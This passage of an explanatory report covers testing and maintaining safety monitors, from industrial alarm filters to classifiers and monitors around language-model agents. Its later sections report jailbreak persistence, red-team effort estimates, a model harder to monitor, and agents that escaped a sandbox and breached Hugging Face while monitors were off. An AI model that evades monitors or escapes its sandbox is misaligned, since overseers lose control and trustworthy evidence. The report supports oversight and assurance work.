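- *Conditions of use.* Each condition that matters needs enough demands to support the claim in that condition. A tenfold risk reduction in fog takes at least 29 foggy encounters. Testers should also check how they label conditions. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved a small share of their clear-day results into the fog category, the estimate for fog improved visibly.
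- *Unfamiliar inputs.* These should be things that could plausibly turn up, such as a deer on the road or a worker in unusual clothing. The test should score whether the whole system stayed safe, which matters more than whether the monitor recognised the input as unusual.
- *Degraded sensors.* Dirt, blur, noise and glare should each appear at several strengths. Mild cases matter as much as severe ones, since Dario's input monitor missed more errors in slightly blurred images than in heavily blurred ones.
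- *Response time.* Testers should time every demand on the hardware that will run in service, under its heaviest expected load, and count a late answer as a failure.
- *Deliberate deception.* This matters if someone could gain by getting past the monitor. The sample-size formula does not cover such a person, who looks for demands that make the monitor fail instead of presenting typical ones. Gas leaks do not do this, so the gas plant mainly needs to consider tampering.
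- *The complete path to the protective action.* A demand should start at the sensor and count as a success only when the valve has closed or the vehicle has stopped in time. If a person has to act, the test should include that person, preferably without warning.

Testing the complete path thousands of times is usually possible only in simulation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes a method for vehicles that replaces the perception software with a statistical model of its errors, simulates whole sequences, and concentrates on errors likely to end in a safety violation. This finds rare failures in far fewer runs than random sampling would need.

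The method assumes that perception is the only source of randomness, so the car always slows in the same way once the software decides to brake. On an icy road, however, braking varies. A plant or carmaker that relies on simulation should therefore repeat a sample of the simulated demands with real equipment, including some for which the simulation predicts failure.

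## Maintaining a monitor in service

Tests before use measure how a monitor performs when it enters service. The monitor may then stay in use at a plant for ten years, while the camera ages and the process changes. Conventional safeguards also deteriorate, so engineers test them periodically.

### The periodic test

Some faults stay hidden until the equipment is needed. A shutdown valve rarely has to close, so one that has rusted open looks the same as one that works. Staff therefore operate the valve on a schedule, which engineers call a *proof test*, and repair it if it sticks.

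Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of *r* a year and staff test every *T* years. The chance of a fault during one interval is about *rT*. On average the fault occurs halfway through and lasts for the remaining half, so the share of time in which the safeguard does not work is

average unavailability ≈ rT / 2.

For the safety valve in the predictive-maintenance example, which has 0.02 hidden faults a year, this gives 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.03 with a test every three years. If demands arrive at random times, these are also the probabilities of failure on demand from hidden faults. The longer interval cuts the valve's risk reduction factor from 100 to about 33.

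The formula works only while *rT* is well below 1, and it assumes that staff repair faults at once and that the test finds all of them. The last assumption often matters most. Suppose the test finds only 80% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years. With yearly tests, the unavailability is then

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (0.02 × 10 / 2) = 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028.

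The few faults that the test cannot find now contribute more than twice as much as all the others.

Testing more often helps only up to a point, because the valve may be out of action during the test. If it is, and each test takes *t* years, the total fraction of time it is out of action is *rT*/2 + *t*/*T*, where *r* is the number of faults a year and *T* is the number of years between tests. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*t*/*r*). For a four-hour test and 0.02 faults a year, the best interval is about eleven weeks.

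### What carries over to learned software

The camera, computer and cables around a trained model can fail, and the formula applies to them unchanged. The model itself does not wear out, and once it has stopped learning it gives the same answer to the same input. But it can lose accuracy because its inputs change, or because the correct answer for the same input changes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, distinguishes several changes that can reduce a monitor's accuracy. In *data drift*, the inputs move away from the training data, as when a plant replaces a camera or a hospital starts to admit older patients. In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, a pattern of readings that used to mean a harmless release of steam could mean a leak after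 a gas plant changes its process. Missing values, wrong formats and bugs in the software that prepares the data can also reduce accuracy.

The periodic-test formula can be adapted to these changes. If harmful changes occur at a rate of *r* a year, and each lasts until the next check, then

average miss rate ≈ normal miss rate + extra misses after a change × rT / 2.

Suppose the gas plant's filter normally hides 5% of genuine alarms, and once every five years a process change raises this to 30%. With yearly checks the filter hides 7.5% on average, and with monthly checks about 5.2%. If operators act on 90% of the alarms they see, the plant has 0.0168 unisolated leaks a year with yearly checks and 0.0147 with monthly ones, compared with 0.0145 if the process never changed.

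The rate *r* is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate the fault rate of a valve from thousands of similar valves, but they have no comparable record of how often process changes impair a particular filter. Staff do know the date of some harmful changes, such as the installation of a new camera, so the plant can retest on that day and rely on scheduled retests for changes that nobody notices.

### Evidence of performance loss

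Good field measurements of how fast deployed detectors lose accuracy are hard to find. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations apply principles such as safety and accountability in working systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production or over long periods.

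Naveed and colleagues' choice of studies was partly a matter of judgement. When two reviewers assessed the full texts, their initial agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers fairness and privacy, so it is only indirect evidence about safety monitors. But it cites an earlier review of AI in healthcare that likewise found little evidence or practical guidance on tracking performance.

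Recent experiments show how much performance can drop, but not how often this happens. In the landing tests by Dario and colleagues, the strongest noise raised the network's error rate from 20% to 82%. The sepsis model's performance varied between health systems, and it could plausibly also vary over time at a hospital whose patients change.

A change in the mix of conditions can also lower performance. Suppose a fleet of cars using the detector tested by Herd and colleagues moves from a region where 1% of encounters happen in fog at dawn or dusk to one where 20% do, with all other encounters in clear daylight. Based on their figures, which are uncertain for fog, the overall detection rate would fall from about 65% to about 57%, even though the model and cameras are unchanged.

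### Why logs don't show missed events

A false alarm leaves a record because somebody investigates it and finds nothing, but a missed detection usually leaves none, or at most one log entry among thousands for alarms the filter suppressed as nuisances. Staff learn of the miss only if another detector catches the event or somebody gets hurt.

Naveed and colleagues note that the correct answers are often unavailable while a model is running. Nirujan and colleagues report that accuracy can fall while processor and memory use stay normal, so ordinary computer diagnostics are no substitute for those answers. In the 2003 blackout, the diagnostics still showed the expected programs running after the alarms had stopped working.

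Staff need evidence from events whose correct answer they know, because counting alarms is not enough either. If the gas plant's control room receives half as many alarms as last year, the plant may have had fewer problems or the filter may be missing more of them.

### Injecting known events

The most direct check is to create an event that the monitor should detect. Staff at the gas plant can release test gas at a detector, which tests everything from the sensor onwards. They can also feed a recorded leak signal into the filter. This is cheaper, so they can do it far more often, but it would not reveal a blocked detector.

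Suppose staff inject five leak signals a month. If the filter starts to hide 30% of genuine alarms, it has an 83% chance of hiding at least one of the five in the first month. But in 23% of months, a healthy filter that hides 5% will also hide at least one, so a single miss should lead to more tests before anyone concludes that the filter has deteriorated.

Small declines in performance are much harder to detect. If a filter's miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, a year of 60 test signals will produce six misses on average instead of three. But a filter whose miss rate is still 5% will miss six or more in about 8% of years by chance. Frequent injection of test signals is good at finding serious failures, but a plant that wants to confirm the original miss rate still needs a test as large as the one done before the filter entered service.

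The test signals should vary, and the filter must have no way to identify them as tests. If every test uses the same recording and the supplier retrains the filter on the plant's logs, the filter may learn that recording and still miss real leaks. Staff should keep test signals out of the training data and the "test" label out of the filter's input. They also need a way to tell operators quickly if a real leak occurs during a test.

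### Auditing what the filter rejected

Staff can also examine a sample of the alarms that the filter held back. This is most useful when genuine alarms are fairly common. Suppose a filter handles equipment alarms and suppresses 10,000 a month. Staff check 500 of these at random and find two that needed action. That is an error rate of only 0.4%, but it implies about 40 wrongly suppressed alarms a month. If operators received 160 genuine alarms in the same month, then

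missed detection rate = 40 / (40 + 160) = 20%.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of suppressed alarms were harmless, even though the filter suppressed one genuine alarm in five. The one-in-five estimate is also imprecise, because two errors in 500 are compatible with about 5 to 144 wrongly suppressed alarms a month, or a missed detection rate of about 3% to 47%.

Random audits are nearly useless for finding wrongly suppressed gas leak alarms. The gas plant's filter would suppress a real leak alarm only about once in 200 years, and staff who checked 5% of suppressed alarms would probably miss it. They should first check the alarms most likely to have been suppressed in error, such as those that scored close to the threshold or came shortly before a repair. This finds more errors per hour of work but can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, so a smaller random sample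 is worth keeping as well.

Hospitals have an advantage in measuring missed alerts because they often learn the correct diagnosis later. They can count how many patients diagnosed with sepsis had no alert in time. This count will be too low if doctors fail to diagnose some patients because no alert appeared.

### Checking for distribution shift

A distribution check compares recent inputs with a reference set, for example by the average brightness of images or the spread of a sensor's readings. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can run continuously. Naveed and colleagues describe shifts in a model's inputs and outputs as substitutes for measuring performance when the correct answers are missing.

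Checking a model's inputs for changes can raise false alarms and can also miss real failures. New lamps in a warehouse may change every image without making people harder to detect. In concept drift, the correct output for a given input changes, but the inputs may look the same, so the check finds nothing while the model gives wrong answers.

Software should compare recent inputs with a fixed reference set, the data from the last full test. If it compares each month only with the month before, a lens can become dirty over two years without any single comparison showing much change.

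Too many checks produce too many false alarms. If a plant tracks 20 quantities every week, and each comparison has a 1% false alarm rate, staff will investigate about ten false alarms a year. A detected shift is therefore a good reason to inject test events, but not to shut the plant down.

### Confirming that the monitor is running

The simplest way to confirm that a monitor is running is a *heartbeat*, a signal that the monitor sends every few seconds. A separate device raises an alarm if the signal stops. The device must not share the monitor's computer or power supply, or one fault could stop both.

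A heartbeat signal is little evidence that a monitor's output is correct. A frozen camera may keep sending its last good image, and if that image shows an empty work area, the network will keep reporting that the area is empty. Software can detect this by checking that each image has a new time stamp and differs slightly from the one before. A stronger test periodically inserts an image of a person and checks that the system outputs the correct signal.

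### Retesting after a change

A new model, threshold, sensor or camera position can invalidate earlier test results, as can an update to the software that resizes the camera's images. The purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the plant of remote updates before they take effect.

The amount of retesting depends on the change. If the plant has stored the monitor's scores from earlier tests, it can work out the effect of a new threshold without staging the events again. If the model is retrained, the plant needs to run it on every test event, including those the old model got right.

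Developers should not keep testing new versions of a monitor on the same hidden test set. If they submit twenty inadequate versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Versions tested on the same events are not fully independent, but repeated attempts still make a lucky pass more likely.

A cautious way to introduce a new version is to run it in *shadow mode*, where it receives live inputs but cannot affect the plant. Staff can review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This won't reveal events that both versions miss, so staff still need to test with injected events.

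Herd and colleagues use evidence from shadow mode to update a separate performance estimate for each situation. When the situation is uncertain, they divide the evidence among the possible situations according to their probability. If the estimated chance of fog is 70%, for example, a missed person counts as 0.7 of a miss in fog. A car maker can therefore keep learning from cars in service without pooling the evidence from all conditions.

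The method assumes that the model's failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, which may not be true after a change such as a new camera. Suppose a detector missed 20 of 1,000 people with its old camera and misses 10 of the first 50 with a new one. The combined miss rate is 2.9%, but the rate with the new camera is 20%. Successes from before such a change should therefore stop counting, unless a test shows that the change did not affect the failure rate.

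### FDA's change control plans

Manufacturers might leave known weaknesses in a medical device if every update needed a new application. FDA addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before making them. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. An earlier final version dates from December 2024.

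A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing those changes
- an assessment of their impact.

FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. All three main routes to the US market allow this: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new kinds of lower-risk device, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

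Plans are voluntary, as FDA explained in slides on the 2024 version, and the guidance is not binding. It also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on the same kinds of patient data. The plan could require each version to catch at least 60% of cases in new test data from several hospitals, and forbid the release of any version that caught less than 50% at any one hospital. Extending the model from adults to children would probably need a separate application unless the plan covered it.

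This arrangement is useful for learned components because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it sees the results. Its value depends on the tests in the plan, since FDA does not examine each later update. It covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the device, so a hospital needs its own checks to detect changes in its patients while the model stays the same.

### Who may switch a monitor off

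Staff sometimes have to bypass a monitor, for example to clean its camera. If a valve tested yearly has an unavailability of 0.01, bypassing it for four days a year adds about 0.011, more than doubling the total. The real effect may be worse, because plants often bypass safeguards during maintenance and start-up, when accidents can be more likely.

The person who authorises a bypass should understand the safety argument and should not be under pressure to restart production. The permit should state which monitor is bypassed, why, and when the bypass ends. At that time the bypass should end automatically or trigger an alarm, because people forget temporary arrangements. The control room also needs a display of all current bypasses, so that nobody disables two safeguards against the same danger.

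While a monitor is out of service, something else has to provide its protection. A worker with a portable gas detector might replace a fixed detector, or a robot might run too slowly to injure anyone. The substitute also needs evidence that it works, because a tired worker on a twelve-hour shift may detect less than the monitor did. Uber, for example, switched off the automatic braking in its Volvo test car and relied on an operator whose attention it rarely checked. If there is no adequate substitute, the equipment should stop.

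An engineer can also bypass a learned component without switching it off, by raising a threshold until the monitor almost never responds, masking part of a camera's view, or muting alerts for eight hours after the first. These changes can remove as much protection as switching the monitor off, so they should require the same permission.

The permit for bypassing a filter must also specify what happens to the filter's inputs while it is off. If the gas plant bypasses its alarm filter, operators should receive every alarm. They may then need an extra colleague, because the safety case may assume a response rate they can achieve only when alarms are filtered.

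### What happens when the monitor fails

When a monitor fails, the equipment it protects can stop safely, continue with a warning or continue without one. The table compares these three responses for a person detector that crashes once a year, takes eight hours to repair and is tested by staff once a year.

| Response to the crash | Average time without the detector | Protection meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
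| Robot stops | 8 hours a year | The robot is not moving |
| Robot continues with a warning | 8 hours a year | A substitute, such as a fence or a lower speed |
| Robot continues silently | about 3,200 hours a year | None |

(The formula rT/2 would give half the year for the last row, which is too high because *rT* is 1. The exact share is about 37%.)

When a monitor detects a problem, stopping is usually best for a robot on a factory floor, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and stopping a chemical process that needs constant cooling can be dangerous. In those cases, designers need a warning and a way to continue safely, such as handing control to a pilot. The warning helps only if the pilot has time to respond and does not get warnings so often that they become routine.

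Continuing silently is acceptable only if the plant does not rely on the component for safety. Even then, a warning costs little.

When a filter or gate fails, the safer response depends on what it controls. A failed alarm filter should normally let every alarm through, while a failed gate that permits hands-off driving should withhold permission. If the driver's hands are already off the wheel, the car also has to keep steering until the driver takes over.

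A crash is easy to recognise, but a model that has slowly become less accurate will keep producing answers. The plant should therefore decide in advance what evidence counts as a failure. For example, if the monitor misses two test events in a week, the plant might have to use a substitute safeguard, and a third miss might require it to shut down until staff find the cause.

### The US nuclear maintenance rule

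A US rule for nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.65, already links maintenance to performance. Operators must track the performance or condition of equipment against goals they set themselves. The goals must be "commensurate with safety" and, where practical, take account of industry-wide experience. If equipment misses its goal, the operator must take corrective action.

The rule covers safety-related equipment, and also other equipment

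- that operators rely on to limit accidents or disturbances, or use in emergency procedures
- whose failure could prevent safety-related equipment from doing its job
- whose failure could cause an emergency shutdown or activate a safety system.

A learned alarm filter could fall under either of the first two categories, whatever it is called. The third includes some components whose false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns or safety-system activations. NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness* lists reducing these among the rule's aims. Unlike the licence renewal review, the maintenance rule also covers equipment that moves or changes state.

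Operators must evaluate their goals and maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle and at least every 24 months. They must balance preventing failures against the time equipment is out of service for testing and maintenance, the same trade-off used to calculate the best test interval. Before maintenance, they must also assess and manage any increase in risk, which would include the risk from any bypass the work requires.

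The rule's approach of checking whether equipment still performs its function suits learned components well. For an alarm filter, an operator could set a goal of at most one hidden alarm in every 60 test signals. However, a review every two years is too infrequent for software whose accuracy can change as soon as someone moves a camera. The rule also exempts operators from tracking performance against goals if they have shown that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment capable of its function. This exemption suits trained models less well, because maintenance probably cannot show that a model still works without measuring its answers.

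The newer Part 53, a licensing framework not tied to a particular reactor technology, imposes a similar duty. *10 C.F.R. § 53.715* (Syfert's unofficial copy) requires a programme to control maintenance and track performance for equipment that is safety-related, or that is not safety-related but significant for safety. If the equipment falls short of its goals, the operator must correct the problem.

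The NRC's July 2026 proposal to modernise reactor licensing includes change control among its major provisions, but not the maintenance rule. Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators may make some plant changes without prior approval. The proposal would let them use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in risk.

That would be reasonable for a pump with decades of failure data. But the risk result for a retrained alarm filter would depend on its miss rate, which the operator would have to measure again because the previous version's rate could not be reused.

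## Filters and monitors around language models

Leaks do not change in response to the gas plant's alarm filter, but some people look for ways past the filters that companies use around language models. These companies also use monitors to watch *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs, opening web pages or changing files. Both the filters and the monitors handle enormous traffic in which dangerous events are very rare.

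### Requests, answers and actions

A classifier can screen requests before the model answers them. This saves computation because the model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. But the classifier has to infer the person's intent, which is difficult because a medical student and a poisoner may ask about the same toxin in the same words.

An output classifier checks the text a user would receive, so it can allow a description of symptoms and block production instructions. But users expect to see text as the model writes it, so the company must either make them wait for the check or accept that they may read part of a hazardous answer before the classifier stops it.

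With an agent, actions matter more than text. A gate reviews each action before it happens, so the agent must wait for permission to delete a folder, for example. This prevents harm but slows down harmless work too. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards lets the agent carry on, and can stop the next action but not undo the last one. That may be enough when harm builds up over hours, but it is little use against an agent that deletes a database in one second.

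OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false, so the safeguard depends partly on the user's judgement.

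### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 10 of every million requests to a language model are hazardous. A classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, but 99 of its 100 alarms are false because harmless requests outnumber hazardous ones by 100,000 to 1.

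If reviewing an alarm takes five minutes, a million requests create 84 hours of work. A service with 100 million requests a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each would review 96 alarms a shift, of which, on average, one would be real. Reviewers would probably start to dismiss alarms quickly. If they recognise only 70% of the real ones, the classifier and the reviewers together stop 69% of hazardous requests.

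The table shows what different improvements achieve per million requests.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10.0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Original classifier, then a second that keeps 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones | 9.4 | 20 | 32% |

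Adding a second classifier helps the reviewers a great deal, whereas improving the detection rate hardly helps them. However, the second classifier also raises the number of missed requests from 0.1 to 0.6 per million, because it can discard correct alarms from the first and cannot add any of its own. The two classifiers may share weaknesses, so the second one's 2% false-alarm rate must be measured on requests that the first one wrongly flagged.

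Blocking flagged requests automatically avoids the work of reviewing them. It also blocks one harmless request in 1,000, which most users would hardly notice. But these errors mainly affect people such as toxicologists and security engineers, who may have a large share of their requests refused.

OpenAI screens its agents in stages, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts false alarms from them to miss less. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside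 evidence before the system alerts a person. This comparison is valuable because the logs do not depend on what the agent wrote.

OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This measures the probes more than it protects anyone. If the probes miss one kind of misbehaviour every time, it has to happen 59 times before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes even one case. (Internal coding work and the main training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.)

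### Why a failure probability does not fit

Using a probability of failure on demand means assuming that the demands do not depend on the safeguard. If a gas detector misses one test leak in 1,000, that rate is a reasonable estimate of how often it will miss real ones.

Suppose a filter blocks 999 of 1,000 hazardous test requests. A person who finds one that gets through can reuse it and share it. The filter may then fail on nearly every hazardous request it receives, although neither the software nor its test score has changed. The failure rate falls again once the developer closes the gap, so no single rate describes the filter over that period.

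Persistence alone greatly improves an attacker's chances. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the filter would have only a 37% chance of stopping all 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of its most capable model that September, accounts for this in one test by counting the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts. The card also reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attempts to slip malicious instructions into material that an agent reads, up from 96.23%. If the attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row but only a 12% chance of resisting 1,000.

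### Effort and time to detection

A developer can instead claim that getting past a filter takes a certain amount of effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid people to attack a model behind classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody found a single approach that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, this result supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that each success takes at least 1,000 hours on average. Participants in a later public challenge defeated a version of the system after what Anthropic estimated was about 3,700 hours of collective effort.

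The figure applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and access, and AI tools can make attackers faster. A more practical version of the classifiers also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about 3,800 requests per million.

The other useful claim is how much of the time a filter can be bypassed. Suppose people find a new way past a filter four times a year, and the developer takes ten days to notice and close each one. The filter can then be bypassed on 40 days a year, or 11% of the time. If the developer takes two days, this falls to eight days, or about 2%. But a dangerous person may choose those days, so neither percentage is a probability of failure on demand.

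Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn effort into an estimate of risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their developer is hypothetical. It hires people to attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort success takes, and enters the result in a model of how far that effort deters misuse. It repeats the exercise after release, so that it can respond when the estimated risk rises. A much simplified version of the calculation is

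extra harmful successes per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success with the model's help.

Suppose 50 people a year try to cause serious harm, and unrestricted help from a language model would raise each one's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.75 successes a year. If only 10% persist long enough to get past the safeguards, it adds 0.075. If someone then publishes a shortcut and 80% get past, it adds 0.6, and most of the protection is quickly lost.

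These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to find better ones. Testers can measure the effort, but hardly anyone knows how many people would try or how soon they would give up. The calculation is still worth doing because it makes these guesses explicit, so outsiders can dispute them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives developers more general advice in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It asks them to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence, plan further assessments after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It does not set a required number of hours. Its emphasis on later assessments seems right, since an estimate of the effort needed to defeat a safeguard can be out of date as soon as somebody defeats it.

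### Where developers rely on these components

OpenAI's description of monitoring varies with the stage of a model's life. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, the "primary lever" is alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend. Monitoring is "an additional layer of protection". By OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, the company was explaining that during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends "more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring". (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment.)

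The table applies the reliance test to four of OpenAI's components. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes one of them, Control Room, a service that can stop any job on the company's research computers.

| Component | If it is absent | If it is silently wrong | Relied on for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors during training and testing | OpenAI's own rules require the work to stop | An agent's escape continues until something else reveals it | Yes |
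| Monitors on customers' use of agents | Alignment and other controls remain | Customers get no warning, and OpenAI's evidence about alignment is wrong | Yes, at least as a source of evidence |
| Classifiers against misuse | Only the model's own refusals remain | The same, but OpenAI does not know it | Probably |
| Control Room | All jobs stop | A job continues after an order to stop | Yes |

For the classifiers, the answer is only "probably" because it depends on how much risk remains after the model's own refusals. OpenAI says the classifiers make harmful help "much more difficult" to obtain, but the card's section on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) reports tests of the model without the classifiers, so those results cannot show how much protection they add.

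In May 2025, Anthropic tied the release of its new model, Claude Opus 4, more directly to such classifiers. It could not rule out that the model had reached a capability level at which its policy required stronger protection against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model with classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time, and its argument for the release depended on them.

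The table's entry about evidence may be the least obvious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of the company's ways of measuring alignment, so a monitor that misses problems also makes alignment, the "primary lever", look stronger than it is. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Astra is also harder to monitor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol.

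That is probably not the whole explanation. Astra was also less likely to break security restrictions in OpenAI's other tests, and most of the evasion OpenAI found occurred when it had instructed the model to evade the monitors. Still, a count of flags is good evidence only if somebody has measured the detection rate separately for each model.

If a model earns less reward whenever a monitor flags it, training favours misbehaviour that the monitor does not detect. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alarm. This removes that incentive to evade the monitor, but any misbehaviour that earned a reward keeps earning it until developers correct the task or the scoring.

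### What evidence developers have published

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not active in those tests, according to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. A monitor can catch problems only in the work it covers, so one that catches 99% of those problems but covers only 80% of the work catches about 79% overall. For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools.

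OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In a real incident that September, the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

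These results are encouraging, but they do not establish a detection rate. Two successes in two fair trials would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 78%. These were not fair trials, because OpenAI strengthened the monitors in response to the incident it replayed, and the September case is known because the monitors caught it. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

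Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. High-priority alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes, and OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. Raj reports a maximum of 35 seconds between Control Room receiving a stop order and the model's output ending. Together, these delays would give an agent about 75 minutes to act after it first does something wrong. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, which removes most of the delay.

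A delay of seventy-five minutes would have been short enough in the Hugging Face case, but it would be too long for an action that causes immediate harm. A developer that relies on later review therefore has to show that the sandbox or a gate prevents this kind of harm.

Control Room is the easiest part to assure. A job needs a valid identifier before it can get any output from a model, and if Control Room is unavailable, no job gets any. OpenAI placed the check in the software that runs its models because that code is more uniform than researchers' own programs and changes less often. But Control Room acts only when ordered to, so it can't stop an agent that the monitors have classified as harmless.

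OpenAI has also begun to use the term "safety case". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main proposals for monitors, which are live detection with few misses, an alert to someone on call, and an automatic pause. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. By November, Raj reports, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. These documents meet the ordinary definition of a safety case only if each one states how much risk is acceptable and how much of the risk reduction comes from the monitors.

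### Language models in plants and hospitals

Plants and hospitals may use the same models, but their filters often have an easier job. Suppose patients send a hospital 10,000 messages a month, and 10 of them describe an emergency. A language model drafts the replies, while a classifier flags possible emergencies for a nurse. If the classifier catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, the nurse receives about 210 messages a month, which one person can read, and 9 or 10 of them are real emergencies. Patients also aren't trying to get past the classifier, so a probability of failure on demand makes sense, and the hospital can measure it with the usual tests. The classifier would still miss about six emergencies a year, so the hospital would need another way for those patients to get help.

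In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Australian and other partner agencies, published the main official advice for industrial sites, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The agencies advise that AI such as language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough. They also call for human oversight and ways to fail safely, and warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills they need when it stops working.

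The advice is sensible, though "almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions and the guidance is not binding. The larger gap is that a language model, like other advisory software, can affect safety without making a decision. Suppose the gas plant uses a language model to summarise the night's alarms for the morning shift, and the summary omits a gas alarm that sounded twice and stopped. If the operators would otherwise have read the full list, the plant relies on the summary. A written rule that always prints gas alarms in full above the summary would remove most of that reliance.

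If an agent has access to plant equipment, someone also has to respond to its monitor's alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams. A plant that counts this monitor as a safeguard therefore has to provide someone to respond to alerts day and night.

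## Which duties should follow from reliance

A plant that counts on a monitor has to staff, test and maintain it, whether or not any law classifies the monitor as safety equipment. The argument for this is short:

1. Assurance duties, such as testing, upkeep and review, exist to justify the risk reduction that other people count on.
2. People can depend on a component in this way whether or not anyone has labelled it safety-critical.
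3. The duties should therefore follow the dependence and not the label.

### Testing the premises

US nuclear rules nearly state that duties exist to justify risk reduction. Part 53, the reactor licensing framework published in March 2026, calls requirements beyond those for ordinary commercial products "special treatment". eCFR's *Definitions* for Part 53 ties these requirements to "the reliability assumed in the analysis". NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) says many older special treatment requirements substituted for direct evidence, because neither routine operation nor tests under accident conditions could show that the equipment would work. Direct evidence is similarly hard to get for learned components, since few plants can stage the thousands of demands needed to support a strong reliability claim.

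Some duties have purposes unrelated to reliance. Under the AI Act, for example, employers must tell workers when they use a high-risk system on them, which would be reasonable even if nobody's safety depended on the system. The argument from reliance neither supports nor weakens such duties, so they need a separate justification.

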